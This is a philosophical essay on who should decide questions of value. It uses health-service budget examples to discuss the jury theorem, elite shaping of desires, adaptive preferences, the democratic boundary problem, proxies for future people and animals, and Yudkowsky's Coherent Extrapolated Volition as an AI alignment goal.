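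The second row shows that if each person is slightly worse than chance, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. Estlund says that people can easily do worse than a coin flip because, unlike a coin, they have prejudices. In a society full of racists, for example, most voters might be wrong about nearly every question concerning race. He also points out that there may be more than two options, and that individuals need to be better than chance by a meaningful margin. But his own example understates the margin needed. He says that 1,000 people with 51% accuracy would almost certainly reach the right answer by majority, but the probability is only about 73%. It takes 10,000 people at 51% to reach about 98%.

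In the third row, each person is still right 55% of the time, but on half the questions a persuasive speaker convinces everyone to give the same answer. That answer is also right 55% of the time, so on those questions the panel does no better than one person. Overall, 101 people now do only about as well as Grace, and adding more people could never raise their accuracy above 77.5%. A panel whose members read the same misleading briefing or share a prejudice would face a similar limit.

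This is a problem for deliberation, which is supposed to let people influence each other. But discussion may also improve each person's judgement. Suppose it raises individual accuracy from 55% to 60% but makes everyone give the same answer on half the questions, and that shared answer is right 60% of the time. The accuracy of a group of 31 then rises from 71% to about 74%, while that of a group of 101 falls from 84% to about 79%. These figures are invented, and real influence is messier, but they show that the same discussion could help a small panel and harm a large one.

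### What would a right answer be?

The theorem assumes that each question has a right answer that doesn't depend on how the group votes. This is true when the group asks whether a drug extends life by two months, but it's less clear when the group asks whether those two months are worth the nausea.

Moral realists can apply the theorem to values because they believe people can get answers about values right or wrong. But because of the credentials problem, they still can't tell whether a panel's members are more or less than 50% likely to be right. Lowering each member's chance from 55% to 45% would make a majority vote of 101 people very unreliable instead of fairly reliable. Relativists could use the theorem to ask whether members correctly apply a culture's standards, once they have specified which culture. Whether constructivists can use it depends on the procedure they think makes an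 answer right. If the right answer is what people would accept under ideal conditions, a real panel may be right or wrong about that. But if the panel's own agreement makes an answer right, members can't have a 55% chance of finding the right answer before they agree, because there isn't one yet.

There may also be no single answer for a vote to find. If one patient rates the quality of life in some state of health at 0.3 and another rates it at 0.6, both may be right, because the same symptoms may spoil one life more than another. Averaging their answers gives 0.45, which may be a fair compromise for a national budget but is not necessarily a more accurate estimate of something both were trying to measure. The theorem applies better to narrower questions, such as whether a proposed rule treats disabled patients worse for no good reason.

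### Does diversity beat ability?

Another mathematical argument in favor of ordinary people is based on differences in how they think. Lu Hong and Scott Page made it in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated agents looking for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value from 0 to 100. Each agent has three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11. It tries each length in turn, checking the number that many places ahead and moving there if it is higher, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher number. In a group, each agent starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no agent can find a higher number.

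Hong and Page compared the ten agents that did best alone with ten drawn at random. The random group averaged about 94.5, and the best group about 92.6. The best agents tended to have similar methods, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough random group drawn from a large enough population will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best individuals. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used the result to argue that an inclusive group can make better decisions than a group of the cleverest people.

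In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is close to trivial because its assumptions already contain its conclusion. They require that at every position short of the best, some agent can find an improvement. A random group that contains every kind of agent therefore can't get stuck, whereas the "best" group in the proof consists of copies of a single agent, which sometimes gets stuck. She also thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness in a search, not of diversity. In later simulations, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that groups of the best performers often did better than random groups when neighbouring positions had related values instead of random ones. Many real problems are probably like that, since a slightly different dose of a drug, for example, usually has a slightly different effect.

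Thompson's criticism does not rule out that a varied group of ten may be more useful than ten people who all make the same mistakes. A health service looking for a cheaper way to provide home nursing could benefit from such variety, because a nurse, a patient and an accountant will notice different possibilities. But the agents in the model all agree on which of two solutions is better. If the patient thinks a new plan is better than the last because it gives him more time at home, and the accountant thinks it is worse because other patients get less, they have no shared standard to guide their search.

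## What are the dangers when an elite shapes what people desire?

A health service that controls what patients can do can refuse to pay for a drug they want. If it could also shape their desires, it might never need to refuse, because they would stop asking. In *Power* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes suggested that getting people to have the desires you want them to have may be the supreme exercise of power. People who obey a rule they dislike still know what they would rather have and can complain to a newspaper, a court or their MP, but someone whose desires have changed has no complaint to make. She may even thank the officials who changed her desires, and they can cite her gratitude as proof that they were right.

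The worry is about an elite, a small group that influences other people's desires far more than they influence the group's. Plato's guardians are an early example, since they would have controlled the city's poetry and schooling as well as its laws. Parents, teachers and friends also change what people want, but usually without doing harm.

### Approval before and after

Suppose a health service covers 100 people. Seventy prefer budget A, which pays for drugs to prolong life, and thirty prefer budget B, which pays for nursing and pain relief instead. The officials favour B and spend two years on films, school lessons and home visits about dying peacefully. At the end, 80 people prefer B and 20 prefer A, so at least 50 people have switched.

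If the officials had kept A and left people's preferences alone, they could have said that 70% of people supported it. Having changed to B, they can say that 80% support B. A has majority support by the preferences people started with, and B by those the programme created. Another vote wouldn't show which preferences should count, because people would vote according to their new ones.

B's larger majority doesn't show that B is better either. With a different script, the films might have produced 80 votes for A. How strongly the approval supports B depends on how likely it would have been if B were the worse option. Let *p* be the probability that the programme produces a majority for B if B is better, and *q* the probability that it does so if B is worse. After seeing the majority, someone who had thought A and B equally likely to be better should put the probability that B is better at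 *p* / (*p* + *q*). To take invented figures, a balanced discussion might have a *p* of 0.8 and a *q* of 0.3, which gives 73%. If a campaign is so skilful that both are 0.95, the probability stays at 50%, and officials learn nothing from the approval about which option is better.

NICE's workshop participants also changed their minds, but they did so because of what they learned about the budget. Counting votes can't distinguish that kind of change from one produced by frightening films, so somebody has to look at how the change came about.

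People's choices about end-of-life care may be fairly easy to influence. In a study published in 2013, the American physician Scott Halpern and colleagues randomly assigned 132 seriously ill patients to fill in one of three forms about their future care. When no box was ticked in advance, 61% chose care aimed at comfort. When the comfort box was already ticked, 77% chose comfort, and when the box for prolonging life was ticked, 43% chose comfort. Some patients may have just gone along with the form, so these figures don't prove that their desires changed. But they show that a hospital could report either a large majority for comfort or less than a majority, depending on which box it ticked in advance.

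### Rulers who speak for the "real" self

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described how an attractive idea of freedom can be used to justify oppression. People want to be their own masters. They notice that they can be slaves to fear or habit as well as to other people, so they distinguish a rational, "real" self from the self that gives in to fear or habit. Then somebody claims to know what other people's real selves want, perhaps by identifying those selves with a nation, a class or a church, and can force people to do things while maintaining that they have chosen them.

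The frightened dying man wishes he cared more about being at home. A doctor might override his request for the drug and say this is for his own good. Berlin accepted that such a claim could sometimes be true, but he objected to the further claim that the man isn't being coerced at all, since his real self agrees with the doctor. If the man protests, the doctor can attribute it to fear, so nothing he says will count against her claim. Some psychoanalysts dismissed gay people's reports of contentment in much the same way.

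Berlin's argument also applies to the health service's 80 votes. If being free means being able to do what one wants, a tyrant can free his subjects by training them to want less. Berlin had come close to defining freedom that way himself, but in 1969 he corrected the definition so that freedom depends on which options are open, whether or not anyone wants them. By this standard, patients lose an option if the officials stop paying for the drug, even if none of them misses it. This standard isn't enough to judge whether the nursing they gain is worth more.

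Berlin's critics reply that none of this follows from the idea of a real self. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in 1979 that people can be mistaken about which of their desires matter to them, for instance when spite gets in the way of a friendship they value, but that this doesn't give officials the right to correct them. Taylor's logic seems right, but Berlin was mostly warning about what happens when people with power use the idea, and his evidence was the history of the twentieth century.

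### Conditioners without a standard

Berlin's rulers at least believe that something is good for their subjects. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagined a scientific elite, the Conditioners, who had given up this belief. He thought earlier teachers had passed on a morality that bound them as much as their pupils, as grown birds teach young ones to fly. The Conditioners would be more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

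Lewis's Conditioners have to decide which values future people will hold, including what those people will regard as a duty. They can't consult their own sense of duty, because they see it as another product of conditioning that they can keep or discard. They can't appeal to the good of mankind either, since they are deciding what people will call good. Lewis concluded that they could act only on whatever impulses they happened to feel, which would depend on things like heredity and digestion. Humanity's final victory over nature would therefore put everyone under the control of a few people's natural impulses.

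Lewis's argument works only if the Conditioners question all their values at once, which people rarely do. A teacher who wants children to be less obedient and more curious is relying on values she already has. A constructivist in Hume's tradition would say that her care for the children is enough to guide her, wherever it came from. Lewis also supposed that the Conditioners had an irresistible technique, which nobody has had. But a smaller version of his problem is realistic. Officials who judge a programme only by how many people end up content with it have no way to assess whether that contentment is good.

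### Who controls the controllers?

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, known for shaping animals' behaviour with rewards, thought such programmes were desirable. In his 1948 novel *Walden Two*, the founder of a planned community explains that he controls people's motives and wishes, so that they do what they want and "the question of freedom never arises". In 1956 Skinner debated the idea in Chicago with Carl Rogers, a psychotherapist who tried to let his clients direct themselves. The journal *Science* published their exchange as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (1956).

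As Dooley explains in *Kuhn and Psychology*, the two men agreed that psychologists had effective means of control but disagreed about using them. Like Weber, Rogers argued that a science can't choose its own purposes, so a science of behaviour could compare methods of control but couldn't show that control was a good idea. Rogers also doubted that good people would end up in charge. He compared behavioural scientists to the German rocket engineers who worked for Hitler and then for the Americans or the Russians, depending on who captured them.

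Skinner replied that everyone controls others and is controlled by them. He saw coercion and persuasion as forms of control, and argued that people think better of persuasion because it is less conspicuous and preserves an illusion of choice. Rogers had reported that clients became more open and creative when their therapist stopped directing them. Skinner answered that control had merely passed to other forces in the client's life. Rogers was unconvinced, and Time's *Skinner's Utopia* later quoted him as saying that Skinner had never been willing to recognise people's "inner experience of choice".

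If control is unavoidable, declining to use it leaves it to somebody else. In *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, Skinner admits that despots could take over a technology of behaviour, "especially if those who are not despots refuse to act" (reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation). He thought it more useful to ask what makes people behave like tyrants than who will be in control (*Cumulative Record*, extracted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation). To understand a controller, he advises in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, look at "the contingencies under which he engages in control", meaning the rewards and penalties that the controller faces (quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022).

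This is good advice, and people who draft constitutions follow it when they make officials face elections and courts. But somebody has to arrange the controllers' rewards and penalties, and whoever does so controls the controllers. In a 1971 review on chomsky.info, Noam Chomsky questioned whether Skinner's claims were scientific and asked what social function they served. He also pointed out that Skinner's approach doesn't rule out a police state whose enforcers live under the harsh laws they enforce.

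Skinner's main premise, that every desire has a cause, doesn't support his conclusion very well either. It still matters whether the cause is one planner or many people who disagree. It also matters whether people can see the influence, because they can argue with an official who asks them to accept nursing but not with somebody who ticked a box before they arrived.

In a related paper, *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, Rogers offered another way to distinguish influences, by whether they produce passive followers or independent citizens. He thought psychologists were learning to produce either, and that the community would have to choose between them. He described an experiment by Richard Crutchfield in which people judged simple matters after learning what the rest of the group supposedly thought. Even when the group's supposed answer was plainly wrong,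 it strongly influenced about a third of the responses. Some people gave way almost every time and others hardly ever. Rogers suggested, admitting that he was speculating, that democratic homes and accepting teachers produce people who resist.

On this view, officials could ask whether a programme leaves people better able to resist the next one. NICE's workshops, where experts disagree, would do better on this test than two years of films. But the test isn't neutral. A community that values obedience or tradition could object that Rogers was making people into the kind of citizens he admired.

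### Dictatorship over needs

In *Dictatorship over Needs* (1983), the Hungarian philosophers Ferenc Fehér, Ágnes Heller and György Márkus argued that the ruling apparatus in Soviet-type societies claimed to know what everyone needed. In their account, it decided which needs were legitimate and how far to satisfy them, and its main aim was to increase the resources under its own control. People had little opportunity to contradict it. They could rarely buy from anyone else, because the state controlled production, and they couldn't form a party or a free union to demand something different. Goods and services then appeared as gifts from a caring state, for which citizens owed gratitude.

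Even without the irresistible technique Lewis describes, rulers who fail to change what people want can still prevent those wants from having any effect. A planner who wrongly decides that families don't need larger flats faces no falling sales or lost election that would reveal his mistake. If people are afraid to speak, he may even get reports that they are satisfied.

The Soviet bloc also provides some evidence that people's desires are hard to manufacture. Poland's communists had controlled schools and broadcasting for more than four decades when they allowed a partly free election in June 1989. The opposition won all 161 of the lower-house seats it could contest and 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Voters had other grievances, including empty shops, so the result isn't a pure test of indoctrination. But the approval that officials had claimed for years came largely from fear and a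 lack of alternatives.

### Desires that nobody left alone

People's existing desires are partly the product of other people's campaigns, so these warnings are not a clear case for leaving those desires as they are. *A Plea for a "Good" Manipulation in Democratic Mass Societies* (Fischer and Illies, 2024) discusses Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations, whose "Torches of Freedom" campaign presented smoking to American women as a sign of emancipation. Bernays believed that a small number of people who understood the psychology of crowds did and should guide everyone else, and he called "the engineering of consent" the essence of democracy. Fischer and Illies criticise him for excusing falsehoods and for relying on unelected corporations. But they think rational discussion alone can't hold a large, divided society together, and they argue for a form of influence through feelings that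 still respects people as rational beings.

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that firms increasingly create the wants their products satisfy, through advertising and by encouraging people to keep up with their neighbours. If so, nobody can defend the production of more goods just by saying that people want them. This is the same self-validation problem that arises when officials shape what people desire.

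Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others, apart from basic ones such as food and shelter. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, he argued, but literature is still important. He added that no single producer determines what consumers want, because each competes with many others. Hayek was right that a desire learned from others can still be worth having. But competition offers less protection when all the competitors encourage the same desire, as cigarette companies did.

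Herbert Marcuse made a more radical criticism in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He called needs "false" if powerful interests impose them on people and thereby keep them subordinate, including most desires to relax and consume in the ways advertisements suggest. He said that individuals must ultimately decide for themselves which needs are false, but only once they are free enough to do so. Until then, it seems that someone else must decide, or at least judge when people are ready. In his 1965 essay *Repressive Tolerance*, Marcuse recommended withdrawing freedom of speech and assembly from some right-wing movements, which is close to what Berlin feared.

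Desires can also adapt without anyone manipulating them. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable as his model for adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he asked why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of a just society if those wants have already shrunk to fit what is available. He distinguished the fox from someone who knows what she is missing and deliberately learns to live without it.

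Deprived people may complain very little. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so they probably weren't that much healthier. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who lacked clean water and had felt no anger about these conditions. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to protest and make demands.

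If we only count preferences, this programme looks the same as the health service's films. In both cases, officials changed what people wanted, and the people approved afterwards. Most readers will think the women's new desires were better, probably because dirty water makes people ill and the women had learned that other villages lived differently. They can't base this judgment on the women's approval, since people approved in both cases.

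### Questioning a desire without overriding it

Nussbaum concludes that governments need a standard other than desire, and proposes a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and taking part in politics. The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), shares much of this view but worries that aid workers may stop listening to poor women if they decide that the women's preferences are adaptive.

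Khader counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive only if it is incompatible with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and the person would probably give it up in better conditions and on reflection. This definition excludes unusual preferences that do no serious harm. It also doesn't imply that the person lacks autonomy, an accusation that tends to make coercion look acceptable. A woman who gives her husband the best food may think she deserves less, or she may want the food but fear he will throw her out. In the second case, her values are fine and she needs somewhere else to live. An outsider has to talk to her to find out which it is, and Khader wants the two of them to work out together what should change.

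This is probably the best available answer to Berlin, because the woman's own account remains evidence throughout, but it doesn't remove the outsider's influence. An aid worker with money to spend can easily get agreement, and someone has to decide what basic flourishing includes. Khader wants people from different cultures to decide that by deliberation and to keep the result vague, which makes it easier to accept but gives less guidance in hard cases.

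Gilabert, in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, argues that people have real interests that differ from what they want. As an objectivist about well-being, he thinks some things are good for people whether or not they desire them. His main example is work. Employees may accept dull jobs under domineering bosses because they believe, say, that anyone who works hard will prosper, or that work is only a way to earn money. He thinks such beliefs help sustain arrangements that frustrate workers' interests in directing their own activity and developing their abilities.

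Objectivism can avoid the self-validation problem. If satisfying desires were all that mattered, Gilabert says, "I am doing what I want" would answer any objection, and people could solve their problems by learning to like them. But somebody has to find out what people's real interests are. Although a standard based on desires is open to manipulation, officials who want power can claim special knowledge of an objective one. Gilabert answers that people have a moral right to set the terms of their own lives, and that this right takes priority over promoting their good. He adds that each person often knows best what benefits her and that taking part in decisions is itself good for people. So he would give workers real options for better work without forcing anyone to take them, and would have philosophers offer their views as hypotheses for everyone to discuss.

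Gilabert says his view has no tendency towards despotism. That is true of the whole view, which includes a right to self-determination. But a ruler could adopt the part about real interests and ignore the rest, so people also need protections that don't depend on the ruler's philosophy.

### Safeguards

People have proposed several protections, and each works better against some of these dangers than others.

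| Safeguard | Danger it meets best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity: officials announce which desires they want to change, and why | Hidden manipulation, and conditioners who answer to no standard but their own | People may know about an influence and still give way to it |
| Consent beforehand | Rulers who claim that someone's "real" self has agreed | The desires people consult may already be adaptive |
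| Reversibility | Approval that a programme creates for itself, and power over later generations | People whose desires have changed may not want to go back |
| Rival sources of influence | Dictatorship over needs, and controllers whom nobody controls | Rivals may share an interest or have very unequal budgets |
| The right to refuse | Coercion in the name of a person's own good | Nobody can refuse an influence they don't notice |

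Publicity forces officials to defend a programme to people whose desires they haven't yet changed, so they can't rely only on the approval it will produce. But publicity may not make the programme less effective. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues used hypothetical forms like Halpern's and told people that a box had been ticked in advance to influence them, but the ticked box still affected their choices.

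Consent is easiest to interpret when one person gives it for himself, as when a smoker joins a course to lose his craving. If 60 of the 100 people voted for the films and 40 against, the majority would be agreeing to have the minority's desires changed as well as their own. Requiring everyone to agree would avoid this, but it might also have blocked the programme in Andhra Pradesh if some of the women had seen nothing wrong with the water.

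Reversibility works better if nobody has to ask for it. The health service could stop the films after two years, keep paying for both the drug and the nursing, and ask people again a year later, though anyone who died in the meantime would not get to choose again. If support for B fell from 80 to 40, the officials would know that much of it had depended on the films. If it stayed at 80, the officials would learn less, because people might have learned something or merely formed a habit.

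Rival sources of influence let people hear what the officials left out. A patients' group could show its own film about the birthday party one man lived to attend, and a nurse could describe what the drug did to him afterwards. Rivals help most if they have enough money to reach the same people and don't depend on the health service for it.

The right to refuse also helps people who don't use it. If 20 of the 100 never watch the films, they can still describe what the others used to want, and the officials can compare the two groups, keeping in mind that people who refuse may differ from the rest in other ways. If refusing means slower treatment, few people will refuse, and the service will lose both the comparison and the people most likely to object.

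## Who has a claim to be included?

Before officials can ask for consent to their films, they have to know whom to ask. Patients with the disease, people who pay for the health service and people who merely live in the country might all give different answers. So far, the main candidates have been people who might judge well. But someone may also have a claim to take part because the decision will affect her, however badly she judges.

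### Voting on who may vote

A group can't decide democratically who belongs to it unless it already has members who can vote on the question. In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem. If a second group decides instead, someone must first choose that group's members, and so on. This regress can arise for a whole electorate as well as for a panel.

Arrhenius gives practical examples in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. Only people living in the city of Stockholm could vote in its referendum on congestion charges, and many people thought suburban commuters should have had a vote too. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement in referendums, while the British government represented people in Great Britain. An old-fashioned unionist might have wanted a vote of the whole United Kingdom, which an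 Irish nationalist would have considered an arbitrary unit, even if both were sincere democrats.

Whelan concluded that democratic theory "cannot itself provide any solution" to such disputes, and Dahl largely agreed. Arrhenius thinks this is too pessimistic. He distinguishes democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power, from democracy as a method of making decisions. A utilitarian may maximise well-being better by following simple rules, such as keeping promises, than by calculating the consequences of every act. Similarly, someone with a democratic ideal can use it to judge whether a list of voters is fair without putting the list to a vote. This stops the regress, but people who disagree about the ideal will still disagree about the list.

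### Four principles

Suppose officials want people to choose between the cancer drug and nursing, and they start with the register of parliamentary voters. The register can include a British pensioner who moved to Spain thirty years ago and now uses Spanish hospitals, but it leaves out a Polish citizen who has worked as a nurse in Leeds for ten years.

The best-known principle gives a say to everyone the decision affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to the intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The principle would add the nurse, whose work may depend on the result, and probably drop the pensioner. It would also drop many taxpayers. Because the budget is fixed, a woman who will never have this cancer, or look after anyone who does, pays the same whichever treatment is chosen.

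But organisers can't always tell in advance whom a decision will affect. Suppose someone proposes to pay for both treatments by closing dental clinics. If the panel rejects the idea, dental patients keep their clinics, so it seems they were not affected and had no claim to take part. If the panel accepts it, they had a claim, but by then it is too late to invite them. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This brings back the dental patients and the healthy woman, who might fall ill. It also brings in patients abroad, whose own health services might copy the decision. Goodin accepts that his principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. The principle is consistent, but it doesn't help an organiser decide whom to leave out.

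A third principle includes everyone who is subject to the decision. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, explains that being subject to a government could mean having a legal duty to obey it or facing coercion for disobeying. Either way, a person risks domination, and a vote gives her some protection. Critics object that states also make laws about terrorism and drug trafficking abroad, so almost anyone could be subject to those laws. Miller replies that a remote threat of prosecution doesn't shape a person's life the way the laws where she lives do. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that even the most credible version of the principle has problems.

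The principle fits the health service rather awkwardly. The service doesn't command a patient to do anything by funding nursing, and he may still buy the drug if he can afford it. But residents must pay the taxes that support the service, so the nurse and the healthy woman would both have a claim, while workers at the drug company's factory in Switzerland would not.

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Suppose a group must choose between nursing, which would give 60 patients one unit of benefit each, and a drug, which would give 40 other patients three units each. If each patient has one vote and votes for the option that benefits them, nursing wins 60 to 40. If their votes are proportional to their stakes, the drug wins 120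 to 60, and the total benefit is larger.

This is attractive if somebody can measure the stakes. But a patient who would get six more months from the drug has three times as much to gain, in QALYs, if the quality of those months, *u*, is 0.6 as if it is 0.2. Officials would need a value for *u* before they could hand out the votes, and *u* is part of what the voters are supposed to discuss.

| Who has a claim | Whom this adds to the register | Whom it drops |
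|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | The nurse, foreign relatives of patients, the Swiss factory workers | The pensioner, and residents whom neither treatment will touch |
| Everyone who might be affected | Nearly everyone, including patients abroad | Almost nobody |
| Everyone subject to the decision | The nurse and other foreign residents | The pensioner |
| Each in proportion to stake | The same people as "everyone affected", with most votes for dying patients | The same people as "everyone affected", and it leaves people with small stakes almost powerless |

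Miller doubts that being affected is enough to give someone a right to take part. Candidates for a job have a great deal at stake, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee, and employees of firms bidding for a government contract shouldn't help to award it. They can still demand that the people who decide give their interests due consideration. This seems right about the Swiss workers. It also counts against giving people votes in proportion to their stakes, since the candidates would then have more power than anyone else on the committee. Subjection can't be the whole answer either, because a resident should have a say in his residents' association's plan to plant trees even though nobody will force him to do anything.

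Miller says that organisers should consider where a decision applies and which issues it covers, as well as who votes. For example, if the drug and the nursing cost the same per patient, the health service could let each patient choose between them. The panel would then decide only how much to spend on each patient, and healthy people would no longer vote on how dying patients spend their last months.

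### When the decision is about values

These principles are easiest to apply when people stand to gain or lose treatment, money or work. But a panel that recommends putting comfort before length of life may change how a society thinks about dying. A healthy man who believes that people should fight for every month of life loses no treatment today, but his children may grow up without that belief. A disabled woman may fear that once people get used to calling some months of life hardly worth having, they will value her life less.

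If such effects count, a decision about shared values affects nearly everyone in the society, whether or not they use the service. If they don't, a panel of patients and nurses could settle a question about the worth of life on everyone else's behalf. Angell and Huseby (2020) point out in *The All Affected Principle* that any full version of the principle has to specify whether every interest counts or only especially significant ones.

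Counting everything would be a mistake, because someone upset that two women in another town live as a couple would then have a claim to a say in how they live. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person's feeling for her own opinion is not on a par with someone else's offence that she holds it. It seems better to count a change in values if it is likely to alter how other people treat someone or what she can do. The disabled woman would then have a strong claim. The man would have one too if doctors might become less willing to prolong his life, but not just because his children might disagree with him. He could object that living among people who share his beliefs is part of a good life, and many religious people would agree. So even who counts as affected may depend on the values in dispute, which is a reason to hear from people like him before deciding whom to include.

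### Speaking for those who cannot

Young children, future people and animals have a stake in many decisions but can't join a discussion. Other people can speak for them as proxies, though someone has to choose the proxies and check whether they are doing the job well.

A sick child's parents usually know her best, but if they can't bear to lose her, they may want treatment that she would refuse if she understood it. An older child can contradict them, and a court can overrule them. Future people can't object to what their proxies say until after those proxies have died. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, cite a conservative estimate of 100 trillion future people, or 10,000 for each person now alive. If proxies cast a vote for each future person, the living would always be outvoted. It is more realistic to give future people a spokesperson without a block of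 votes, and some countries already have ombudspeople for the future. But a government can weaken a proxy it finds inconvenient. Hungary had a separate parliamentary commissioner for future generations from 2008, but in 2012 it made the commissioner a deputy to the general ombudsman.

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that nobody can affect people who live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle doesn't require including them. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known argument for a similar claim. Policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people will exist. If a woman born in 2300 would never have existed without today's policy, it is hard to say that the policy made her worse off. Yet most people think it would be wrong to bury leaking nuclear waste that will injure whoever lives nearby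 in 2300. If they are right, her interests deserve consideration whether or not she counts as "affected".

Animals have a stake in the choice between the drug and nursing because companies test drugs on them. An animal charity and a drug company would probably choose different proxies for them, and even impartial proxies can be wrong. In 1965 a British government committee recommended against fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages. In a study published in 1973, hens given a choice preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh the committee had recommended.

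The hens could correct their proxies because researchers had found a question the hens could answer by walking. Nobody can put a question to people who will be born in 2300. When people can't correct their proxies, it would help to have several proxies who disagree in public, and to trust them mainly on claims that require little guesswork, such as that people in 2300 will want clean water.

### Consulting people's better selves

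Another proposal is to consult hypothetical, improved versions of everyone instead of actual people or their proxies. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested this as a goal for an AI far more capable than humans. The AI would work out what humanity would want if everyone had more knowledge and quicker minds, had matured longer together, and had become "more the people we wished we were". This applies something like a full-information account to the whole species.

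The AI would model people's minds, predict how their wishes would develop, and act where the predicted wishes agreed. A wish would count for less if the prediction was very uncertain, if the person contradicted herself, or if she could hardly understand the wish today. The strength of a preference would matter as well as the number of people who held it, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky was already revising these rules when he published them.

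He wanted the process to start from all living humans. He argued that programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and that favouring their own side would give others a motive to fight over the machine. He asked what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building it, and concluded that he should follow the same advice and include everyone. He also wanted people to be able to undo mistakes. Humanity as a whole could later decide to give each individual separate control, or to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, but individuals who already had separate control could not go back and redesign the whole process.

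Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later version of the proposal, adds that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people might agree on without bargaining. This boundary includes babies and uncontacted tribes, partly because they will live in the future the AI shapes. A reader's comment on the article disputes that the boundary is obvious. Rich people might want votes in proportion to their present influence, and traditionalists might want to include everyone who has ever lived. Equal votes would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

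Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects that the proposal leaves out every other being that can suffer. He compares this with consulting only men's improved selves. On reflection, men might care about women's interests as much as their own, but women would have good reason not to rely on that. Moret thinks animals have even better reason not to rely on humans, given what people do to them on factory farms. He would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

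Yudkowsky replies that animals would count through the people who care about them. In a world with such an AI, few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small minority who strongly opposed hurting them should be able to prevent it. If people would, on reflection, want animals to have their own say, the process could give them one. He adds that nobody knows what an "improved" squirrel would want.

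In 1820 James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, made a similar argument about women. He wrote that they could do without the vote because their fathers' or husbands' interests included theirs. Yet for decades afterwards, English law gave husbands control over most of their wives' property.

Rules that favour strong feelings can also help cruel people. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital article, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to a form of bargaining that starts by giving everyone an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven worth 1 to each person, and 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. For the 99%, a randomly chosen dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would prefer an outcome worth 0, so the cruel 1% could demand almost everything in return for doing no harm.

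Including animals directly has its own difficulties. Women could say what they wanted when asked, but a hen would have to be changed so much to follow arguments about the future that she would barely still be a hen, and whoever designed the changes would largely determine her new wishes. Moret answers that any sentient being at least wants not to suffer. That justifies protecting hens from cruelty, but a fixed rule could do this with less guesswork. Yudkowsky distrusts fixed rules because he expects that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. But his decision to start with only humans is also a fixed rule, and only humans would get to correct it.

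Moret warns that an AI that tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create vast numbers of minds that are easy to please. He would therefore count only beings that exist when the AI acts and add others once they exist. He also admits that his proposal might provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off.

### Would a correct prediction be enough?

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that even if an AI could predict an election result with certainty, announcing the winner wouldn't replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens' deliberating and voting. They think the same is true of deciding which questions scientists should study, since people form their values partly by discussing them. Their reasoning would also apply if a health service cancelled a panel's ten-hour discussion about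 months and comfort and published a computer's prediction of what the panel would recommend, even if the prediction were certain. They would still let AI suggest priorities, and they accept that people can delegate many routine choices because full deliberation takes a lot of time and effort.

A prediction can have theoretical authority about what a panel would say without giving anyone practical authority to act on it. People also lose something if the discussion never happens, even if the decision is the same, because nobody has had to answer objections and no panel member can explain the result to a patient who loses by it. Yudkowsky denied that his imagined process would have moral authority, and thought people should work out their own philosophies. He warned that otherwise they might one day ask their better selves a question and be told that asking their better selves was the only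 method they knew.

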